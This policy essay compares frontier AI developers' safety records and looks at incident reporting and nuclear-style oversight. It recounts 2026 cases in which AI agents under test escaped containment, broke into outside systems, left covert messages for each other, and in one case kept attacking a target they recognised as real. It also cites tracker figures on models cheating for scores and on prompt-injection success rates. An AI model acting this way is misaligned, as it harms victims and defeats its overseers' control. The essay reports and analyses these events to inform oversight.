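# Regulating safety across many frontier AI developers of uneven competence

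## Why uneven developers are hard to regulate

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their newest models write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's network or work towards a biological weapon, and developers sometimes fail to keep a model within the limits they set for it. Governments have begun to treat these companies somewhat like other regulated operators of hazardous activities, such as airlines and the owners of nuclear reactors. But the companies differ widely in skill, money and care, and a severe accident at any of them could hurt people who have never dealt with that company.

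Much of the policy debate goes back to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, some of them then at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons for singling out the most capable models for regulation. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, so even the developer may miss them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse. Models can also spread quickly to people who get around the safeguards.

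From there they argued for three building blocks of regulation:

- a process for setting safety standards, and for revising them as the technology moves
- registration and reporting duties, which let a regulator see what developers are doing
- a way of making developers comply, for instance an authority that can find and punish violations, or a licence for releasing (perhaps even for training) a frontier model

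Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They also warned of overregulation and admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too loose for a statute. They suggested starting with models trained using a very large amount of computation. Several laws now do this with a training compute threshold, which is the total number of arithmetic operations at which a legal rule takes effect. US state laws set it at 10^26.

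### Who the frontier developers are

Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied for the lead in AI capabilities in November 2026. In *AI #195*, the newsletter writer Zvi put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one capabilities index and three points behind on another, and listed a new top model from Alibaba. A month earlier, Google had released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta Muse Wonder. Both models had excellent benchmark results, but in *AI #190* Zvi was not yet ready to trust those results.

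The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has a longer list. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose nine companies, mostly by their place on a public ranking of models and their continued investment: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

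Nine developers is probably too few to plan for. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve had kept the promise and six had not, and named Alibaba and DeepSeek as companies that had never made the promise. Those twenty firms include some that are well short of the frontier today, such as Cohere and Naver, but leave out Moonshot, a Chinese company with capable models.

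Several of these companies release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by six months, a downloadable model could match the best closed models of December 2026 by the middle of 2027, and its developer could not recall it. A regulator that knew three companies well would soon need to know ten or twenty, some of them abroad.

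### How far their safety practices differ

Three published comparisons cover these companies, and the scores are far apart in all three. The broadest is from the Future of Life Institute, whose staff collected company documents, press reports, benchmark results and questionnaire answers from five of the nine companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, using 37 indicators and weighing them as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is 4.3 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. Mistral came last with 0.33, and DeepSeek and xAI also failed.

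These grades partly reflect specific gaps. Four of the nine companies have published no safety framework. xAI has one, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed risk threshold to a decision about release. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. The leaders also have gaps. No company had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people to cause harm, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad internal use.

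The distance between top and bottom has grown. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the lowest of eight companies had 0.98. Since then xAI has dropped from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while the top three have barely moved. (The institute added two indicators and one reviewer in between, so small changes mean little.)

The meaning of a grade is less clear. The Future of Life Institute relies on what companies choose to publish and cannot check it, so a low grade may mean that a company has bad practices or only that it published little. Two of the indicators, whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, cover actions that don't make a model safer.

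Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, made a narrower but more detailed study of the wording of the twelve frameworks. They scored each one from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Cohere 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores are low, but the standard was deliberately demanding. A company that copied its peers' best existing provision for each criterion would reach 51%, so most companies could do much better without inventing anything. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, which is an established practice.

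The scores rate written frameworks, and a company may not do what its framework promises. xAI undertook to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. Conversely, a company with sound practices and a thin framework would score lower than it deserves. METR, a research nonprofit, compared the same kind of policies without scoring them, and notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Cohere and NVIDIA do not focus solely on catastrophic risk, which may partly explain their low scores. The scores are also dated, since in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34%. In addition, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

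The third comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers only disclosure. It checked whether thirteen companies disclosed 100 items of information, from the sources of training data and the water a training run consumes to whistleblower protection. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports did considerably better, so the score depends heavily on effort. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the items between editions, which may explain some of the fall.

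| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | middle group (average 36) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | middle group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | middle group |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | middle group |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | no framework | not scored |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | no framework | middle group |
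| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | bottom group (average 15) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | no framework | middle group |
| Mistral | 0.33 | no framework | bottom group |

The comparisons agree roughly on the top and bottom of the list but poorly on the middle. DeepSeek has a failing grade for safety practice but is in the same disclosure group as Anthropic. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind on the wording of its framework, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Meta lower in all six domains, including two where the gap was a single step.

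Testing models directly is a useful check because the results do not depend on what a company says. In December 2026 the startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of how models behave when they act as agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In a second test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model was reading. They succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. Open-weight models generally did worse. But Google made both the best model on the second test and a very poor one on the first, which is a reason for caution about ranking whole companies as careful or careless.

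### Danger and control are separate questions

None of these scores measures how much damage a company's models could do. The risk to the public depends on both that potential damage and how well the company controls its models, and a company with very dangerous models may control them far better than a company with weak models controls its own.

Anthropic has the best grade and also some of the most dangerous models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in the major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks without human guidance. When Anthropic released a successor with safeguards in June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the highest grades, are also the two whose agents broke into other organisations' computers during 2026. By contrast,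 DeepSeek has a failing grade but had no model in the top ten when the institute chose which companies to grade.

So a regulator who relied only on safety grades would spend too little time on Anthropic. Relying only on capability would mean ignoring DeepSeek until it caught up, when it would have powerful models and no published safety framework.

### Ten developers, two of them careless

A hypothetical example shows how much the worst developers can matter. Suppose ten developers have equally dangerous models. Eight are careful, and each has a 0.5% chance of a severe accident in a given year. Two are careless, and each has a 10% chance. The chance that all ten avoid an accident that year is 0.995^8 × 0.9^2, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance of at least one.

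If a regulator halved the risk from the eight careful developers, the 22% annual chance of an accident would fall to about 21%, compared with about 13% if it halved the risk from the two careless ones. Even if the careful eight became perfectly safe, the other two would still leave a 19% chance of an accident every year. In this example, rules that mostly improve companies that are already careful reduce the total risk very little, however many companies they improve.

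This example assumes that an accident at any of the developers would be equally harmful, and the result depends on that assumption. Together, the two careless developers cause an average of 0.2 accidents a year and the eight careful ones 0.04, a ratio of five to one. If an accident at a careful company were more than five times as harmful because its models were more capable, the eight careful companies would account for most of the expected harm. This is a serious qualification, since the best-graded companies do have the most capable models, and it is a reason to watch the leaders closely as well as the rest.

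The arithmetic also assumes that accidents are independent, and they would not be. Developers hire some of the same contractors and copy one another's methods, so a badly built test environment or a flawed safeguard could fail at several companies in one year. If each company's own risk stayed the same, this would lower the chance of at least one accident in a year below 22% but raise the chance of several. The 0.5% figure also no longer describes the risk from a careful developer's model if thieves copy its weights and run it without safeguards.

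Careless companies can also weaken safety at the others. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, some of them now make a pause conditional on what competitors do, which its reviewers thought created an incentive for a race to the bottom. If they are right, better conduct at the two careless developers would also lower the risk at the other eight, and the sum above understates what a regulator gains by concentrating on those two.

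### What a regulator cannot see

The regulator usually does not know which two developers are careless, though the argument so far assumes it does. A company knows how its staff handle a worrying test result, whether managers overrule them, and what its models do internally. The regulator sees only what the company publishes, and a careless company can publish much the same document as a careful one. Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent auditing, an outsider cannot tell a company with good habits and little paperwork from one that makes good promises but follows through poorly.

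Track records are of limited help because severe accidents are rare even at bad companies. In the example, a careless developer has a 59% chance of going five years without one. If the regulator initially thinks a developer has a one-in-five chance of being careless, five clean years should lower that estimate only to about 13%. A single accident in the first year would be much stronger evidence, raising the estimate to 83%, but it would come too late to prevent the harm.

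The developer may also be unaware of the risks its models pose. If dangerous capabilities can arise without anyone noticing, as Anderljung and colleagues argued, then an honest developer may have nothing to report. A duty to disclose gives the regulator only what the developer knows, so learning more requires someone to run tests.

### The regulator's instruments

Other industries have long had to deal with hidden and uneven risk, and their regulators mostly use five instruments.

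Under licensing, an operator needs an authority's permission before it begins an activity or releases a product. The operator has to make its case first, so a regulator can in principle stop a careless company before it does harm. But the regulator must be able to judge the case, and every delay holds up careful companies too. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026, one of which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

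In an inspection, the regulator's own personnel examine an operator's premises, records, staff or systems. Inspections are the most direct way to address the regulator's lack of information. They can cover internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company), which outsiders otherwise learn very little about. They require inspectors who understand the systems they examine, and the companies they inspect are trying to hire the same people.

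In a third-party audit, the examiner is a private body that is neither the operator nor the regulator. This brings in scarce expertise, but the operator often picks and pays the auditor. Some proposals address this with an independent verification organization, a private assessor that holds a government licence or credential. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors.

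Incident reporting requires or encourages operators to tell the regulator when something goes wrong. The most useful reports are often about near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, because near misses are more common than accidents. If they were twenty times as common, each careless developer in the example would have about two a year and each careful one about one every ten years, so a regulator could tell them apart fairly soon. That works only if both report honestly, and the careless developer may not notice its near misses. US state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term each statute defines separately.

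Tiered obligations are stricter for operators that are larger, more hazardous or have worse records. They let a regulator focus on the greatest risks and spare small firms duties they could not meet. Tiers can be based on revenue or training compute, which are easy to measure, but these are better indicators of how dangerous a developer's models might be than of how well it controls them. A tier based on past conduct would better reflect control, but the regulator would need inspections, audits and reports to establish each developer's record.

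## The 2026 agent break-ins and who was told

During 2026, AI agents that frontier developers were training or testing broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using software tools. The known damage was small, so these events are a useful test of whether regulators hear about near misses. In California and Australia, developers could decide whether to report the break-ins. Officials and the public learned about them from one victim that detected the intrusion and from developers that chose to disclose them.

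### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, running as agents, could exploit software flaws when the agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the intrusion to 11 July and describes the loss as a limited amount of private data and some credentials.

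Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement, and then disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. At the time, it could identify the attacker only as an autonomous AI agent and did not know whose agent it was.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on 21 July. In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives a less flattering account based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked, found they had already been revoked, and only then learned that its models were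 responsible. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI did notice unusual activity on its own network, but Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's alert.

OpenAI had also had earlier chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident after agent activity knocked out an internal service. It then repaired the service and resumed testing. The people leading the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. By 8 July, the agents were back on the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

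The list of victims grew as OpenAI went through its records. On 28 July it added accounts on four other online services, and in the August post it added a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. According to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. A first report written within days will usually be incomplete, so a reporting rule needs to require updates as well as set a deadline.

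### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June, several weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an OpenAI agent gathering information on public health spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three government websites in all and opened both public and private files. The private files held general Medicare data. OpenAI's internal investigation found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' health records, according to *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech broadcaster ČT24 that cites Reuters.

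OpenAI did not notice the breach until August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in a message to a low-level public email inbox. When Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, OpenAI had not yet formally notified the government. The public learned of the breach in late September. OpenAI later apologised for the break-in and for taking months to find and report it, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

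### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found that Claude had broken into real systems at three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

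Anthropic wrote to all three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. Code from one of the runs had also executed on 15 real systems, at least one of which belonged to a company the model was not targeting, so even identifying the victims in such a case takes effort.

The tests ran in an environment supplied by Irregular, a contractor that builds cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. That fairly describes how the incidents began, but one older model kept attacking in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real.

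Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI. Meta's exposure, and another at Google, reportedly came through the same contractor that Anthropic used. If so, problems at one small supplier affected three leading developers.

### How long everyone waited

The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Where a company gave only a month, the table shows the shortest and longest delays the dates allow.

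| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic and three organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | from 11 July | 18 June | earliest in April |
| Who detected it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| When the developer knew | 20 July | August | 24 July |
| When the developer told the victim | by 21 July (the victim had already caught the attack) | 10 September | 27 July (reached two of three) |
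| When a government heard | by 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI | Anthropic's account mentions no notice |
| When the public heard | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | late September | 30 July |
| Days from event to developer's knowledge | 9 | 44 to 74 | 85 to 114 |
| Days from knowledge to telling the victim | 1 at most | 10 to 40 | 3 |
| Days from event to telling the victim | 10 at most | 84 | 88 to 117 |
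| Did an AI incident law require a report? | no | no | no, going by California's thresholds |

The victim revealed the Hugging Face break-in, and the developers' own reviews revealed the other two. Journalists added detail and pressure but did not uncover any of the break-ins.

Most of the delay in telling victims came before the developer knew about the break-in. Anthropic's earliest victim waited at least 88 days, and the company knew about the break-in for only the last three. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have saved that victim two days. It would have helped more in Australia, where OpenAI waited between 10 and 40 days after discovery to give notice, though most of the delay there probably also came before discovery. A reporting deadline therefore does little unless developers are also required to look for break-ins.

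OpenAI was also much faster when the victim had already gone public. It announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in within a day of making the connection, but took at least ten days to write to Australia about an intrusion that nobody outside the company had noticed. Two cases are too few to show that publicity explains the difference. Anthropic told its victims in three days even though nobody had publicly accused it, but this was in the week after OpenAI's announcement, when other developers could expect the same questions.

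The developers' explanations are fairly ordinary. At OpenAI, one team's observations did not reach the people handling a related incident. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections before testing began, watching the logs in real time and reading the transcripts more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An outside inspector would not need to understand how a model works internally to ask whether anyone was reading the logs.

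### Why California's definition missed the break-in

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, September 2026) reported that the state did not consider the Hugging Face break-in reportable. The statute's definition of such an incident has four clauses, and an event need meet only one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

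- The first clause covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the clause fails whatever happened to any weights.
- The second covers harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The statute reserves that term for a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind. A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight is on the list, and so is a model evading its developer's control, so the break-in was the right kind of event. It was far too small.
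- The third covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI did lose control of its agents, but again there was no injury.
- The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It does not apply to behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit.

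The fourth clause comes closest to covering the incident, and it is the only one that requires no actual harm. Its exception for evaluations probably does not settle the matter, because OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit attacks on a practice target, not to make agents escape from OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", which would help anyone arguing that it showed an increased risk. The word "deceptive" is harder to satisfy, because agents can break through a barrier without misleading anybody. One lawyer could argue that secret messages between agents were deceptive, and another could answer that the agents were using a channel nobody had thought to watch. Because the wording is so open, the developer makes the first judgement about whether it has anything to report.

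The same thresholds would have excluded the Medicare and Anthropic break-ins. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* points out that California's thresholds are high and that supporters of stricter rules want them lowered to cover events like these. Under the current thresholds, the state gets almost no reports of near misses.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If its definition of an incident had been wide enough to cover the break-ins, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report the one at Hugging Face, and Anthropic until 8 August to report its three. Both companies went public well before those dates. OpenAI would have met the deadline for the Medicare intrusion only if it had discovered it on or after 26 August.

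It is also unclear when a company has "discovered" an event. One OpenAI team saw the forbidden internet access in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the leaders who could have worked out what it meant knew too little to do so. If discovery means any employee has seen the event, a company has to build ways to get bad news to senior managers quickly. If it means senior managers have understood the event, a badly organised company gets more time than a well organised one.

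Even a timely report would have gone only to the state, because SB 53's incident section does not require anyone to tell the victim. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Confidentiality may encourage candour, but an organisation with an intruder in its systems needs to know at once. Hugging Face knew about an attack but not whose agent was responsible, while for about a day OpenAI saw signs of misbehaving agents and had no clear idea where they had been. An agency that received reports from both companies could have matched them.

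### OpenAI's amendment and the subpoenas

On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. Constantin describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training or evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that models could not get around a company's internal controls.

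OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose that party's confidential information. This would be an improvement because it sets no minimum number of injuries and no billion-dollar threshold, and the word "could" brings in some near misses. It would cover Hugging Face, at least the most serious of Anthropic's cases, and probably Medicare, since the agent opened private files. But it applies only to threats to third parties. The events of late May took place mainly inside OpenAI's own systems, so the warnings that might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in could still have gone unreported.

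The request to cover models in training addresses a fairly narrow gap in SB 53. The law already requires the state to ask whether an incident involved a model's internal use, so unreleased models are not automatically exempt. However, it defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it, and it is less clear whether that includes a model still in training. An explicit rule would settle this, but it would not have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable unless the harm thresholds had also changed.

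In September, Governor Gavin Newsom took up a broader version of the idea, telling state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Depending on how the agencies define such incidents, this could include failures inside a developer's own network.

Meanwhile, state attorneys general used an older power, the subpoena. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced one to OpenAI on 24 August, after a group of states had written to the company demanding transparency. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced another on 30 September, 81 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. He said it was part of a wider inquiry into other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing the information and had strengthened its safeguards and notified affected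 organisations.

A subpoena can compel a company to produce internal records, including ones it would never have volunteered, so it can reveal more than an incident report. But an attorney general has to know there is something to ask about. Both subpoenas followed public disclosures, and no official could have sent one to Anthropic about its April break-ins before Anthropic found them.

### Australia's plan for binding duties

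Australia has gone further than California in proposing new law, but has not yet passed any. After OpenAI's notice, the government ordered the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet to lead a rapid review across its agencies. On 10 November it released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It withheld the full report, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave national security as the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

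*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, lists the recommendations, several of which bear directly on reporting. One is for mandatory reporting, within a set time, of agents' cyber incidents and other misaligned behaviour, which roughly means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Another is for legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A third is for agencies to consider changes to the criminal law, such as a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company has failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

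The review only asked the government to consider the new offence, though some press reports presented it as settled. OpenAI is currently unlikely to face consequences in Australia because its agent apparently broke no existing law. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The companies would have to:

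- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government plans to put the bill to parliament in 2027.

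It has not yet defined "frontier AI company", or said whether the test will depend on training compute, capability, revenue or something else. It also hasn't defined "serious risk", "incident" or "rapidly", which could mean a day or a month. Piper Alderman adds that it is unclear how large the penalties would be and whether they would apply to directors personally. California's experience suggests that the definition of "incident" will matter most, because a high threshold could mean the law doesn't cover another case like the Medicare portal.

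The plan's duties apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI, whose models accessed the Australian websites during training, has business there to lose. A developer with no Australian business could do the same damage from abroad and might have no duties to the regulator.

Criminal penalties can discourage prompt reporting. A developer that checks its old logs, finds a break-in and reports it may be supplying evidence for its own prosecution, while one that never looks avoids the problem. A parliamentary committee on AI has suggested a compromise, which Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. Regulators could not base penalties on information that companies had to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but they could base them on what they found through independent investigation. Aviation has long protected some reports of safety errors for a similar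 reason. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not include them in its November announcement.

The committee also wanted evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to their systems. Most of the delay is the weeks before a developer knows about a break-in, and inside evaluators address that better than a reporting deadline can. The proposal would need capable people, and the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

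OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting. They acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary.

### Good grades did not prevent the break-ins

The two best-graded developers may have had break-ins partly because they have more capable models and test those models' hacking abilities harder, with some safeguards switched off. But the tests were supposed to be contained, and at both companies the containment failed in ways that ordinary checking might have caught.

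The leading developers may still be more careful than the rest. We know about Anthropic's break-ins only because Anthropic reviewed its old test runs and published what it found. The victims hadn't noticed, so Anthropic's record would still look clean if it hadn't checked. A developer with weaker monitoring could have undetected break-ins today. Anthropic's models needed only basic techniques, and OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' hacking ability soon. A regulator could therefore conclude very little from a lack of reported incidents at xAI or DeepSeek.

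This complicates any rule that puts developers in stricter tiers based on their incident records. If the regulator only counts reports, a company that searches 141,006 runs and reports three break-ins looks worse than a company that searches none. A fairer rule would consider whether the developer searched, how long it took to find the problem and how quickly it told the victim. Anthropic did poorly on detection and well on notification. OpenAI did badly on both in the Medicare case, but in the Hugging Face case it acted quickly once it had made the connection.

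Competence also varied within companies, which a single grade for each company would hide. OpenAI had employees who could spot the forbidden internet access in May, but the company still could not get that knowledge to the people who needed it in July.

Irregular is not a frontier developer, so SB 53's reporting duty does not apply to it. Anthropic now says that testing contractors need the same monitoring and hardening as a developer's own systems. If Meta and Google were also exposed through Irregular, an inspector who visited the company in the spring could have found a weakness affecting three developers.

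## Nuclear power in the United States: graded inspection and peer review

American reactor owners also varied widely in competence in 1979, when mechanical failures and a poor emergency response led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some companies owned several reactors, and others were local utilities with only one. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of how the industry responded to the accident, Joseph Rees describes utilities that had been running reactors much as they ran coal plants. The accident had only very minor effects on the health of people nearby, but it put every owner's business at risk, including those that ran their plants well.

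Two bodies have overseen the owners since then. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, existed before the accident and became much stricter afterwards. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private nonprofit that the owners founded in 1979 to examine one another.

### How the NRC inspects a plant

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating plant. They check, for example, that valves close, pumps run and backup equipment can supply power. Teams from the regional offices visit to inspect engineering, radiation protection, security and emergency planning. Every plant gets these baseline inspections, however good its record. Just before the cuts of 2026, these inspections took 2,012 hours a year at each site, or about one person's working year, according to *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*,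 the written vote of one of the NRC's commissioners.

Inspectors can look at only a small sample of a plant's equipment and records, but they often find problems the owner has missed. *NRC's Engineering Inspections* (2017), a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the industry, draws on nearly sixty inspection reports. In one case, at Indian Point in New York, a leak in a cooling-water pipe grew from an eighth of a gallon a minute to eight gallons, and staff dismissed the change as insignificant. A month later the room held several inches of water. The owner then assumed that a pump would prevent flooding, until NRC inspectors pointed out that the pump would have no electricity in an accident.

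The group did not think that plant workers were incompetent or dishonest, since the workers had nearly always believed that everything was fine. The group opposed a plan to let owners replace some NRC inspections with self-assessments, partly because employees might avoid examining problems they already knew about. A formal finding would mean extra paperwork for a problem already on an employee's to-do list, and he might not want to take the blame for one he had inherited. NRC inspectors have biases too, but they know less about where a particular plant's problems are hidden and have less reason to avoid them.

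Every quarter, owners also send the NRC performance indicators such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. The NRC gives each indicator and each inspection finding a colour, from Green for very low safety significance through White and Yellow to Red. When a problem relates to reactor accidents, its colour usually depends on how much it raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than one in a million is Green. White goes up to one in 100,000, Yellow up to one in 10,000, and anything above that is Red.

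These colours determine a plant's place in a table called the Action Matrix. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets out the current version:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the owner identified itself | Baseline inspections |
| 2 | Any other White results | Also inspects the owner's analysis of the cause |
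| 3 | One Yellow result | Also checks how far the problem extends; a senior regional official meets the owner |
| 4 | Two or more Yellow results, or one Red | Also examines management and safety culture; requires written commitments; commissioners question the owner |
| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the owner can or will run the plant safely | Orders a shutdown |

This system, the Reactor Oversight Process, began in 2000. It replaced a scheme in which the NRC graded a few broad areas every 18 to 24 months and put some poor performers on a watch list. Critics thought the old grades were subjective. As the Union of Concerned Scientists explained, the new process measured nearly two dozen areas, reported every quarter and specified in advance what the NRC would do if a plant's performance declined. An owner can therefore predict how the NRC will respond to a bad result, and an official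 who would rather avoid a confrontation has less room to do so.

The NRC can still depart from the matrix, and it has listed 23 occasions since 2000 when it did. In 2015, for example, it moved Monticello, a plant in Minnesota, to Column 2 when the rules would have put it in Column 4. The agency's most senior staff official has to approve each departure and tell the commissioners, which leaves a record.

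### Palo Verde's decline and recovery

Palo Verde, a three-reactor plant west of Phoenix, shows how the matrix works when an owner does not recognise its own decline. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), Arizona Public Service, the company that ran the plant, refused to accept the early warnings and attributed them to isolated occurrences and statistical anomalies. When one reactor moved into Column 2, the NRC sent more inspectors, who found several more problems of the kind the company had called isolated.

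The plant's performance then got worse. The NRC issued a Yellow finding because air in the pipes supplying the emergency cooling pumps might have stopped the pumps from working in an accident. A later White finding, over a faulty backup generator, put the third reactor in Column 4 in early 2007. The owner replaced the plant's senior management as the plant moved into worse columns of the matrix, and the reactor stayed in Column 4 until 2009.

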